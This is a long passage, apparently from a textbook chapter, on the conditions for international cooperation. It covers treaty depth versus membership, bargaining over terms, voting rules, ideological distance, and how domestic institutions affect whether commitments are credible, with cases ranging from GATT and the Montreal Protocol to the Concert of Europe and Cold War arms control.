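A randomly chosen state proposes a list of members and a limit for each. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Otherwise no state is bound, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once a treaty takes effect, its members play a repeated game like the one described earlier, in which if one cheats, the others return to their old levels for a time. The proposer offers each of the other members just enough to make it sign and comply.

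In the main example, four states would each like to emit 1 unit and the fifth would like to emit 2. With no treaty they emit 6 in total.

| Emissions | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the high emitter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other low emitters | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| High emitter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Excluding the least willing state, the high emitter, makes three of the remaining four cut less. They value its reduction highly and would accept deeper cuts of their own to get it. In general, adding a member to the treaty never loosens the limits on members other than the proposer. The proposer's own limit may loosen, but by less than the others tighten.

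The weak point is participation. In the same example, the high emitter would rather stay out of the treaty, because its payoff is −0.74 inside and −0.55 if the others go ahead without it. The model rules this out by assuming that a single refusal stops the treaty for everybody, though Gilligan admits that real treaties rarely work this way. In the membership game described earlier, a party could stay out while the rest carried on, and large coalitions of equal members fell apart. Different duties keep reluctant members from weakening what the others do, but transfers, closed markets or something else may still be needed to make them join.

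Some matters require a single policy. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, and European governments argued about whether a "hard core" should adopt the euro first. They also set conditions on deficits and inflation that kept some countries waiting. Gilligan found no such argument at the founding of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. Its members could keep different tariffs, and they soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world. A few well-known cases can't prove the theory, but they match its prediction about when members will disagree over how broad membership should be.

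### What trade and treaty records show

Dilution should then be hard to find in GATT, but Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, looked for it there and in GATT's successor from 1995, the World Trade Organization (WTO). They measured depth by how much more two countries traded when both were members. Their data covered 1948 to 2012, with about 681,000 observations, each of one country's imports from another in a single year. They controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and for anything that affected a single country in a particular year.

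In 1948, when GATT had ten members, joint membership raised trade by about 20 percent. The effect shrank as more countries joined and was no longer distinguishable from zero beyond about 60 members, a size GATT reached around 1964. The WTO had its strongest effect in 1995, when it had 98 members, but the effect had faded by 2005, when it had about 148. The journal version, Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, reached the same conclusion.

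The GATT result is fragile. When Bearce and colleagues used a stricter method that also counted pairs of countries with no trade, they found no benefit from GATT at any size, although the WTO's effect still declined as the organization grew. The number of members also rose in almost every year, so anything else that made membership matter less over time would look like an effect of size.

Newer estimates are much more favourable to both organisations. *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (2025) used data on 186 countries from 1980 to 2016, included trade within countries as well as between them, and found large, positive effects. *On the heterogeneous trade and welfare effects of GATT/WTO membership* (2024) found a large average effect on trade in manufactured goods, with wide variation between countries and greater benefits for poorer members. A large average effect could hide a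 decline over time, but it is hard to reconcile with an effect that had vanished by 2005.

Environmental treaties allow a different test, because researchers can compare many that are open to the same states. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006. They then estimated how each design feature affected the number of ratifications, controlling for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

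| Feature of the treaty | Estimated effect on ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | no significant effect |
| Enforcement | no significant effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid for any member | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |

Specific targets discouraged states from ratifying, as the theory of dilution predicts, but inspection and penalties apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues concede that the penalties in these treaties may have been too weak to worry states. Aid to developing countries is associated with about seven and a half times as many ratifications, a difference that is probably too large to be the effect of aid alone. Most of the world's states are developing countries, so governments may include aid when they want nearly every state to join.

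The coding is also coarse, because it records only whether each feature is present. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases have the same score on every feature, though their histories were very different.

Farias and Roger (2023), in *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making*, came closer to testing Gilligan's claim by identifying the treaties that set different duties for developing countries. Deeper treaties had fewer members when duties were the same for all, but more members when duties differed. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since most did not separate the two kinds of treaty. But only 6 percent of environmental treaties set different duties, and these tend to be larger and more recent, so their other features may account for part of the pattern.

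### Agreeing to a deal, but not to the same deal

Few treaties set different duties for different members, which is odd if such duties work so well. One likely reason is that a common cap requires states to agree on one number, whereas separate limits for eleven states require them to agree on eleven, and every state will argue that its own limit should be looser.

Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that students of cooperation had paid too much attention to cheating and too little to disputes over whose terms to adopt. Two states that need compatible radio equipment both lose if they choose different standards, but each would prefer the other to adapt. Suppose a common standard is worth 4 a year to the state whose standard prevails and 2 to the other, and having no common standard is worth 0 to both. Once they have agreed on a standard, neither gains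 by breaking the agreement, so better inspection would not help them settle whose standard to use.

Krasner argued that power usually decides the outcome. A strong state may determine who takes part in the talks, adopt its own standard first and leave others to follow, or use threats or rewards on another issue. He found that in international broadcasting and satellite observation, the strongest states needed nobody's consent and did what they wanted. States developed common rules for radio frequencies, where signals can interfere with each other, but the terms reflected the distribution of power. A mixed coalition may therefore hold together well under terms that its weaker members resent.

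James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, linked bargaining over terms to the problem of cheating. States must first agree on terms and then keep them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they are more likely to keep the terms, because a state that breaks them has more to lose. But they will also have to live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

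The radio example shows how strong this effect can be. A state that accepts the worse terms now gets 2 every year. If it holds out for *n* years, it gets nothing during that time and 4 every year afterwards, provided the other side gives in. With a discount factor of δ, holding out is worth more if

4δⁿ > 2, or δⁿ > 0.5.

A state with a discount factor of 0.6 would hold out for one year at most. At 0.9 it would hold out for up to six years, and at 0.95 for up to thirteen. In the repeated game described earlier, all three values are high enough to sustain restraint, so the states best able to keep an agreement may take the longest to reach one.

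Holding out makes sense only if the other side might give in first, and it lasts longest when neither side knows how long the other can wait. Gilligan's model excludes holding out by assuming that all states know each other's preferences, so they accept the first proposal. Real negotiators know much less, especially about partners whose politics and interests differ from their own. When talks among such states fail, observers may conclude that the states did not trust each other to comply, when they may have disagreed over how to divide the gains.

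A fixed term can ease the dispute, because a state that gets the worse deal can expect to renegotiate it. The fur seal treaty ran for fifteen years before any party could leave. But a very short term would make enforcement a problem again, since a party that expects the agreement to end soon has little to lose by cheating.

### When one member can block a decision

Voting rules determine how much influence the least willing member has. In the example with eleven states, suppose that each votes against any cap below its present emissions. A simple majority can adopt a cap of 6, which leaves total emissions of 51. A two-thirds majority requires eight states, so the cap rises to 8 and total emissions to 60. Under consensus, where any member can block a decision, state 11 can prevent any cut.

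The same two-thirds rule protected the strict cap when the small group admitted new members one by one. A rule that requires broad agreement protects whatever is already in place, so its effect depends on what happens if members fail to agree. Under GATT, for example, a panel report needed consensus, so a country found to have broken the rules could block it. Bearce and colleagues cite an estimate that only two fifths of rulings for the complaining country led to full compliance. In the WTO, a panel report stands unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it.

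Consensus continued to cause trouble elsewhere in the WTO. Any member can block the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 American vetoes had left the court with one judge, two fewer than it needs to hear a case. The Doha Round of trade talks began in 2001 under a rule that nothing was agreed until everything was, and members effectively gave up in 2015. Bearce and colleagues attribute the WTO's fading effect on trade largely to such vetoes. They treat the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, as an exception that the United States and the European Community forced through. The two left the old agreement and offered their trade concessions only to countries that accepted all of the new one, so a country that refused would lose the concessions it already had.

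A more recent case is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include Russia, the United States and most European countries. They decide by consensus which goods to put on the common lists, and each member applies the lists through its own laws. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members could not agree on many of the important additions that Western governments wanted, and those governments blamed Russia. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't check each case, but Russia had an obvious reason to block controls that would apply to itself.

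The other members kept the arrangement but worked around it. Britain, France, Spain and Canada were among those that wrote new controls on quantum computers and other advanced technology into national law. In September 2024 the United States introduced similar controls and waived some licence requirements for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent ones. The European Union followed in 2025 by adding blocked items to its common list. These governments in effect formed the small, willing group that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, and the American waiver gave others a reason to join it.

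Such a group can achieve a lot if its members control most of what it wants to limit. The five willing states in the earlier example emitted only 15 of the 66 units, so even a very strict cap would have achieved little. By contrast, a handful of countries make the most advanced equipment for manufacturing computer chips, and they can restrict it without Russia's consent. However, governments acting through national laws may define the same product differently or control it at different times, which leaves gaps for exporters to use.

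The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave its members different duties within a single treaty. It entered into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet their obligations. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help pay for the change, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties eventually set the deadline for ending the use of CFCs at 1996 for richer countries and 2010 for poorer ones. Every state in the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

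The Montreal Protocol's voting rule also differs from Wassenaar's. The parties first seek consensus on tighter limits for chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so no single state can block a stricter limit and neither group can impose one on the other. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with outsiders, so the later deadlines and the fund can't fully explain its membership.

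The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also gave its members different duties, but it set targets only for industrial countries. A few months before governments adopted it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound industrial countries without also binding developing ones in the same period. The United States never ratified the protocol. Lighter duties for some members can drive away those with heavier ones. Montreal's different duties were easier to defend because its poorer members had to give up the same chemicals as everyone else, only later. CFCs were also far cheaper to replace than fossil fuels. Even so, a delay like Montreal's would not have met the Senate's condition.

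## Differing values and trust between states

A later deadline or a payment can make a treaty worth signing, but each government must still expect the others to comply. Many scholars think this expectation depends on shared values, because governments more readily believe promises from a government that wants the same kind of world. Others, often called pluralists, reply that states with opposed values have kept important agreements without agreeing on the reasons for them.

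"Different values" can mean at least three things. Governments may have different final aims, as when one wants to overthrow every monarchy and another wants to preserve them. They may share their aims but rank them differently, as when both want peace and an end to revolutions but only one would break the peace to stop a revolution. Or they may differ only in their beliefs about the danger, as when both would fight a revolution that was about to spread to their own country but disagree about whether it will spread. This last kind isn't strictly a difference in values, though it often looks like one from outside.

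### The case for shared values

In *Systems of States* (1977), the British scholar Martin Wight compared groups of states that dealt with each other through settled rules and institutions, including the Greek cities, ancient China and modern Europe. He concluded that such a system needs "a degree of cultural unity among its members" before it can form. According to E-International Relations, an academic website, Wight argued that each system arose where people felt they belonged to one civilisation and looked down on the "barbarians" outside it. This made it easier for them to agree on common institutions.

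*Culture and international society* (Buzan, 2010) takes from Wight the claim that a society of states becomes unstable once it expands beyond its original culture. European states spread their rules by conquest and pressure. Decolonisation after 1945 then tripled the number of members and gave states from every culture equal legal standing. On this view, the rules now rest on a much weaker foundation. Buzan contrasts this account with another, in which civilisations influenced each other throughout the expansion. He adds that a global society could have started out culturally diverse, perhaps along the lines of the Indian Ocean trading system before Europeans arrived.

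Wight's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. States that have traded, fought and exchanged envoys for centuries come to share a good deal of culture, so the unity may partly result from the system. Wight also noticed, but didn't resolve, an ambiguity in how much unity he meant. Buzan cites Alan James's complaint that "common culture" in Wight could mean a deep historical inheritance or merely a set of agreed rules. If agreed rules are enough, the claim is true by definition.

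Karl Deutsch and his co-authors made a more exact claim in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They studied security communities, which are groups of states whose members can be confident that they will not fight each other. In some, the members had merged under one government. In others, which Deutsch called pluralistic, they had stayed independent. E-International Relations lists three conditions for the pluralistic kind:

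- the members' major values are compatible, so far as they bear on political decisions
- each government can respond to the others' needs quickly and without violence
- each can predict how the others will behave

The first condition requires values to be compatible, but they need not be identical. Countries with different religions can meet it if their governments don't make policy on religious grounds. Kupchan (2010) reports in *How Enemies Become Friends* that Deutsch's team also found pluralistic communities easier to build and preserve than mergers, because members kept more of their autonomy. Even so, a security community is far more ambitious than a fishing quota or a limit on missiles. Two states can keep a quota while preparing for war with each other, so lasting friendship may require more than restraint does.

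### How ideological distance undermines promises

*The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), by the political scientist Mark Haas, explains how different values might cause distrust between states. It covers the period from the French Revolution to the end of the Cold War. Haas summarises the argument in *Ideologies and International Relations* (2012). He defines an ideology as the political principles that leaders value most and use to justify their rule, such as monarchy, communism or liberal democracy.

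Leaders judge a foreign government partly by how much its ideology differs from their own. If the difference is large, they assume its intentions are hostile and expect a conflict eventually. Friendly behaviour does little to reassure them, because they regard it as temporary. They also fear for their position at home, since the success of a rival ideology abroad might encourage its supporters in their own country, and the rival government might help those supporters. Leaders therefore discount the rival's promises, prepare for conflict and may try to replace its regime with one like their own, all of which gives the rival good reason to be hostile.

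The repeated game described earlier shows how much damage expecting hostility can do. Each side received 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual breach, while a lone breach gave 5 to the side that breached and 0 to the other. With these payoffs, a discount factor δ of 0.5 was enough for restraint if each side expected the other to hold back. Suppose instead that a leader thinks there is a chance *h* in every period that the other side will breach anyway.

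Compared with mutual breach, restraint gains the leader 2 if the other side holds back and loses 1 if it doesn't, which averages 2 − 3*h*. The arrangement survives into the next period with probability 1 − *h*. Breaching now gains 4 if the other side is still holding back, and nothing more after that. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if

(2 − 3*h*)/(1 − δ(1 − *h*)) ≥ 4(1 − *h*).

If *h* is 10 percent, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. It is 0.70 at 20 percent and 0.87 at 30 percent, and above about 36 percent no discount factor is high enough. The leader's belief is enough to end the arrangement even if the other side is entirely sincere.

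Haas's main example is the failure of Britain and France to ally with the Soviet Union against Germany in the 1930s. Léon Blum, the French prime minister, wrote that fear of communism was cancelling out fear of Germany. In March 1939 Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he felt "the most profound distrust of Russia" and suspected its motives. But in the same letter he wrote that the Soviet army could not mount an effective offensive and that Poland, Romania and Finland hated or suspected the Soviet Union. Chamberlain had military and diplomatic reasons to refuse an alliance, and we can't tell from his words how much ideology added to them.

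Other evidence fits Haas's argument better. He finds that rival parties in the same country often view the same foreign government very differently, and that those closer to it in ideology find it less threatening. The country's geography and military strength are the same for both parties, so they can't explain the difference. *The Ideological Peace* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, finds that members of the public also consider foreign countries that share their left-wing or right-wing views less threatening, and are less willing to support sanctions or force against them.

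Haas argues that ideological enemies can cooperate, but that they need stronger incentives, take longer to agree and tend to separate sooner. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and Germany broke it by invading less than two years later. Britain allied with the Soviet Union within weeks of the invasion. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) adds that such alliances depend on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home. A government that fears revolution has more to lose from a revolutionary ally than a government that feels secure.

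Similar ideologies don't guarantee cooperation. The Soviet Union gave communist China enormous aid in the 1950s, and Haas cites internal documents to show that ideology was an important motive, but by the 1960s the two were enemies. The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that an ideology can divide its followers if it calls for a single leader of the movement, because each government claims the role.

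### Agreement without shared reasons

Pluralists start from the rules that states need even if they agree on nothing else. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull argued that every society needs some protection against violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises and some stability of possession. States can want these things for different reasons. A communist state needs secure borders to build communism, while a monarchy needs them to preserve the throne. Bull's rules of coexistence therefore limit the use of force, require states to keep agreements and protect each state's authority over its territory, without setting a common purpose.

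Bull was only partly a pluralist, however. His definition of a society of states includes some common values as well as common interests. Buzan notes that Bull accepted Wight's view that the main historical examples had grown from a common culture, and that he was pessimistic about how well such a society would hold together after decolonisation. Explaining why states want rules of coexistence is also easier than explaining why they keep them, since a state that wants secure borders in general may still be tempted to seize a neighbour's province.

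Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, studied how people with opposed principles agree within a single country. Judges often settle cases through what he calls "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on the result and a narrow explanation for it but leave the deeper reasons open. People may likewise support a law to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. If they had to agree on one reason before passing the law, they might never pass it. Sunstein (1995) explains in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

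People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Legislators who can't agree on a pollution limit may tell an agency to set a "reasonable" one. A treaty with terms this vague may be easy to sign, but its members then have to argue over every application. A specific limit, such as 100 missiles, leaves less to argue about, even if the sides accepted it for different reasons.

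Sunstein was writing about domestic law, where a court can decide for one side and the other normally has to obey. States that sign a treaty for different reasons usually have no such court. Their reasons may also start to matter when circumstances change. A government that wants to end whaling for good and one that wants to hunt whales sustainably can both accept a ban while whales are scarce. Once the whales recover, the government that wants to hunt will think the ban is no longer needed, and the other will want to keep it.

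A third argument, from the Australian international relations scholar Christian Reus-Smit, is that international orders developed among people of many cultures and did not usually rest on a common one. Rulers had to decide which differences to recognise and what authority to give each group. He calls the resulting arrangements diversity regimes. In *Culture and Order in World Politics*, Phillips and Reus-Smit argue that international institutions organise cultural differences and rank some groups above others, rather than simply removing culture from international politics.

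The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Rethinking Culture and Order in World Politics* gives the Ottoman millet system and Qing China's Lifan Yuan as examples of diverse orders. Under the millet system, recognised religious communities managed many of their own affairs. The Lifan Yuan was the office through which the Qing governed Mongols, Tibetans and others. These examples show that a diverse order can last for centuries, but they are poor models for a coalition of independent states because an emperor ruled the groups and could enforce the terms.

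The 1648 Peace of Westphalia is a closer match because it was a bargain among rulers who considered each other heretics. It gave Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists legal standing within the Holy Roman Empire but left out smaller sects. The Institute notes that such arrangements also create grievances among those they exclude or rank low, which lead to struggles for change. A coalition can therefore manage differences without removing them, though it may have to revise its terms as the excluded groups gain power.

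### Which similarities matter

Kupchan takes a position between the two sides. He asks how rivals reach what he calls stable peace, in which they stop competing for security and no longer consider war with each other a real possibility. In his account, one state makes a concession, usually because it faces too many threats at once. The other responds, and both begin to show restraint. Contacts between their societies then grow, and finally leaders and writers start to describe the former enemy as a friend. Early on, each side becomes confident only that the other won't exploit a concession. Later, it trusts the other's character enough to stop checking every move.

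Three conditions help this process along. The first is institutionalised restraint, meaning constitutions, parliaments or customs that limit what a ruler can do at home. The second is compatible social orders, so that closer ties don't threaten the people who hold power in either country. The third is cultural commonality, mostly in ethnicity, race and religion. Kupchan considers the second and third necessary but the first only helpful, because some absolute rulers showed restraint abroad despite facing few limits at home. Democracy is therefore not required, and the continuing rivalry between Greece and Turkey shows that it is not enough either.

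Social order matters because a treaty between governments also creates winners and losers inside each country. An aristocracy may welcome peace with another aristocratic state but resist close ties with an egalitarian one, since these could threaten its privileges. Not every difference is harmful, though. Kupchan describes Stephen Rock's argument that a manufacturing country and a producer of raw materials have less to compete over than two manufacturers, and a naval power and a land power are less likely to clash than two land powers. Rock nevertheless thought such countries' political systems had to be similar.

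Kupchan's condition about culture is the hardest of the three to test, because he accepts that people can redefine who belongs to their group. European Catholics and Protestants fought for generations and now mostly regard each other as fellow Europeans, and Norwegians no longer define themselves against Swedes. If leaders create some of this commonality while making peace, not all of it can be a condition for starting. Kupchan is also explaining friendship, which requires much more than sustained restraint. Even if he is right, enemies may be able to keep a limited agreement without meeting any of the three conditions.

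### The Concert of Europe

After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in 1815 to meet regularly, and they admitted France in 1818. The resulting Concert of Europe had few written rules, but its members generally refrained from taking European territory without the others' consent and from exploiting trouble in smaller states to gain an advantage over each other. None of the five fought another until 1854.

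In Kupchan's view, the Concert was a successful security community for more than three decades, even though Britain and France were becoming more liberal while the other three members defended absolute monarchy. He thinks two things offset this difference: aristocrats dominated all five countries, and the members agreed not to interfere in each other's domestic affairs.

This agreement did not protect smaller states, and the members soon divided over them. In 1820 revolutions forced the kings of Spain and Naples to accept constitutions. At a congress in Troppau that November, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to reverse such revolutions, by force if necessary. Britain rejected this claim, and France kept its distance. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, objected to the general principle but was willing to let Austria send an army to Naples to protect its own interests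 in Italy. Like Sunstein's judges, the powers could accept the same action as long as they did not have to endorse the same reason for it.

The split was also smaller than the labels "liberal" and "conservative" suggest. Castlereagh disliked revolutions, and his government had restricted public meetings and the press at home in 1819. Like the Austrian minister Metternich, he wanted peace and order, but he ranked the independence of states above the suppression of revolts. The two men also saw the danger differently. Metternich feared that a revolution in Naples would spread to Austria's Italian lands, while Britain faced no such danger.

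The quarrel ended the regular congresses. France invaded Spain in 1823 to restore the king's full powers, and Britain objected but stayed out. By 1834 the three conservative powers had their own agreements on intervention, and Britain and France had formed a rival alliance with Spain and Portugal.

The powers continued to show territorial restraint despite their differing values. When the Belgians rebelled against their Dutch king in 1830, the five powers met in London and promised to seek no territory or special influence in Belgium. The French king refused the Belgian crown for his son, and in 1839 all five guaranteed the new country's neutrality. Luck helped, since the Russian tsar had wanted to support the Dutch king but a revolt in Poland kept his army occupied. Ideology did not determine every alignment. In a crisis over Egypt in 1840, Britain sided with the three conservative powers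 against France.

Kupchan dates the end of the Concert to the revolutions of 1848. Industry and commerce had grown faster in some member states than in others, and their governments had responded differently to the rising middle and working classes, so their social orders were no longer compatible. Others date the end to the Crimean War, which Britain and France entered against Russia in 1854. Similar values alone do not explain either ending. Russia had sent an army in 1849 to save the Austrian emperor from Hungarian rebels, yet five years later Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies, though it did not fight.

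A change in final aims probably did more damage. Louis-Napoleon, who came to power in France after the 1848 revolution, wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815, which earlier French governments had accepted in practice. The members had restrained themselves for decades despite disagreeing about revolutions, but that restraint depended on all of them preferring the existing settlement to a war over a new one.

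### Arms limits between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union were much further apart. Their social orders were incompatible, and each hoped the other's system would eventually disappear. Haas quotes Ronald Reagan calling the Soviet Union an "implacable foe of freedom" whose purpose would not change. The two states nevertheless limited several kinds of nuclear activity.

| Agreement | What it limited | How long it held |
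|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Beyond the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977, but both sides continued to observe it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Until the United States withdrew in 2002, despite a Soviet breach in the 1980s |
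| Second strategic arms treaty (SALT II), 1979 | Missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits for those with several warheads or cruise missiles | Never ratified, but both sides largely kept to the lower limits until the United States exceeded one in 1986 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed final aims, but both accepted restraint because they ranked survival above victory. Both feared a nuclear war that would destroy them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made that fear vivid, and the test ban followed within a year, helped by public alarm about radioactive fallout. Each government needed to believe only that the other wanted to survive, not that it meant well, and each could use satellites to count most of the other's launchers.

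These limits varied in depth. The launcher freeze of 1972 changed little, as Downs and colleagues pointed out. The ABM Treaty required more, because both countries had begun to build missile defences and agreed not to protect their whole territory. The reasoning behind it was that a country with a good defence might attack first because it would no longer fear retaliation, and that its rival would build more missiles in response.

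Soviet leaders had not always accepted the case for limiting missile defences. When American officials proposed such limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that offensive weapons, not defences, were immoral. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The political scientist Emanuel Adler credits American scientists and strategists with spreading the idea to Moscow. Soviet leaders may also have feared that the United States would build the better defence. In either case, a shared belief that a race to build defences was dangerous, or could be lost, made a deeper agreement possible without either side changing its final aims.

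By the 1980s, American and Soviet leaders no longer agreed about whether a defence against nuclear missiles would make the world safer or more dangerous. In 1983 Reagan proposed a defence in space that he hoped would make the missiles useless. When he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, both wanted to avoid a nuclear war and were ready to disarm on a vast scale. They discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the defence to laboratories.

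Shared fear did not always prevent cheating. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty did not allow, and admitted the breach in 1989. It also ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons. Fear of a common disaster gives each side a reason to want arms limits, but a government may still think it can secretly break them and remain safe.

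The deep cuts came with the treaties on medium-range missiles in 1987 and strategic arms in 1991, while Gorbachev was abandoning much of the ideology that American leaders feared. This supports Haas, since the agreements deepened as the ideological distance shrank. But the Soviet Union also accepted inspectors on its territory in these years, after long resisting them. American confidence may therefore have grown partly because leaders thought better of Soviet aims and partly because they could check what Soviet forces were doing.

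## Differing domestic institutions, promises and inspection

The Soviet Union was hard to check partly because of its institutions. The state owned the factories, censored the press and tolerated no opposition that might have asked about a new radar. In the United States, newspapers and congressional hearings revealed a good deal about missile defences. Institutions also affect how much other governments can trust a promise. Some leaders risk losing office if they break one, and some need a legislature's consent to change course. Other leaders can reverse a policy quickly, or may lose power to a rival whose supporters never liked the agreement.

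### What it costs to break a promise

Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. The idea extends to promises of restraint. If voters would punish a leader for breaking a treaty, other governments have more reason to expect the leader to keep it.

In the repeated game described earlier, mutual restraint paid 3, mutual breach 1 and a lone breach 5. Suppose that a leader who breaches first also loses *c* at home, once. Restraint then holds if

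δ ≥ (2 − *c*)/(4 − *c*).

A penalty of 1 for a breach lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.33, and a penalty of 2 removes the temptation. But supporters who despise the other side may applaud a breach. If their applause is worth 1 to the leader, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz tested audience costs on American adults. He described a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. In 2011 Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for the effect in real crises and found little of it. Leaders mostly avoided threats clear enough to commit them, and the public cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it was consistent. Both studies concern threats to use force. A leader who quietly exceeded a fishing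 quota would probably face less disapproval, since voters would first have to hear about it.

Other people in government may also be able to stop a leader from breaking a promise. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls them veto players, because policy can't change without their consent. Suppose a country limits its emissions to 100 under a treaty, and its president would prefer 140. If the president can decide alone, he or she will raise the limit. If the legislature must agree and would prefer 80, the limit stays, because any change would make one of them worse off. But if the legislature would prefer 120, both gain from a looser limit, so a second veto player protects an agreement only if it doesn't want to change it in the same direction as the first.

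A country's institutions can make a treaty hard to join but easy to leave. The US Constitution gives the Senate a vote on joining a treaty but does not mention withdrawal. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, and a court dismissed a challenge by 32 members of the House. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. A partner judging how safe an agreement is should therefore look at the rules for leaving it, which a country's democracy score doesn't measure.

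Domestic constraints on leaders matter most in powerful states. Cowhey's *Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitment* (1993) studied Japan and the United States and argued that domestic politics can hold leaders to a commitment even when nothing abroad compels them to keep it. He thought few other countries would give an international regime more than token support unless great powers could commit themselves credibly.

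### Changing majorities and changing leaders

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). Democracies let today's majority overrule yesterday's, so a promise that was popular when a leader made it may have no majority behind it when it falls due. Voters don't even have to change their minds. Suppose three equal groups rank what to do about a treaty as follows:

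- group 1: keep it, renegotiate it, leave it
- group 2: renegotiate it, leave it, keep it
- group 3: leave it, keep it, renegotiate it

Groups 1 and 3 would rather keep the treaty than renegotiate it. Groups 1 and 2 would rather renegotiate than leave, and groups 2 and 3 would rather leave than keep it. Whatever the government does, a majority prefers something else, and the outcome depends on which two options come to a vote.

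Gartzke and Gleditsch also found that democratic allies were less likely than others to join a partner's war. However, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. She read alliance treaties from 1816 to 1944 to see what each one required, and found that democracies were less likely to violate them. The definition of reliability matters because an ally that stays out of a war it never promised to fight hasn't violated its treaty.

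Democracies generally have a reputation as the more reliable allies, notes IGCC, a University of California research institute on conflict and cooperation. That reputation may not be enough to reassure partners with a lot at stake. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Poland raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, despite President Biden's pledge to defend all NATO territory. But Poland borders Ukraine and had reason to rearm even if it trusted the pledge completely.

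Elections often replace one leader with another who relies on much the same voters. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, therefore distinguished changes of leader from changes in the social groups that support the leader. They examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 to see which ones a member ended before the agreed date. Early endings were more common after a leader with different supporters took power in a non-democracy, but such a change had no detectable effect in democracies.

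This doesn't show which kind of state is the safer partner overall, because democracies change leaders more often. Suppose that in a democracy the leader's supporters change in 25 percent of years, and one change in ten ends an agreement. Suppose that in a dictatorship they change in 5 percent of years, but half of the changes end an agreement. In both states, an agreement then has a 2.5 percent chance of ending each year.

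Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the comparison to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies again kept more consistent policies on alliances, votes and sanctions when a leader with different supporters took office. Trade policy became more likely to change after such a change of leader in both democracies and other states. They conclude that democracies' foreign policies are at least as stable as those of other states, and often more so. The trade result matters for restraint because a limit on fishing or emissions resembles trade policy more than it resembles an alliance. Such a limit creates winners and losers at home who know what they have gained or lost, and a new government may owe its election to the losers.

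Other members can also give people in a country a reason to replace a leader who cheated, by refusing to deal with that leader but promising to resume cooperation with a successor. The threat is strongest where people can easily replace their leader. A change in a leader's supporters can also end hostility that the old government had no interest in ending. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* finds that rivalries between states are more likely to end after such a change.

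### How much an inspector may see

A leader with every reason to keep a promise may still have trouble proving that they are keeping it. A state could show that it isn't arming by allowing inspections, which would save both sides the cost of an arms race, yet states rarely agree to this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who can see whether a state is arming can often also see how to defeat it.

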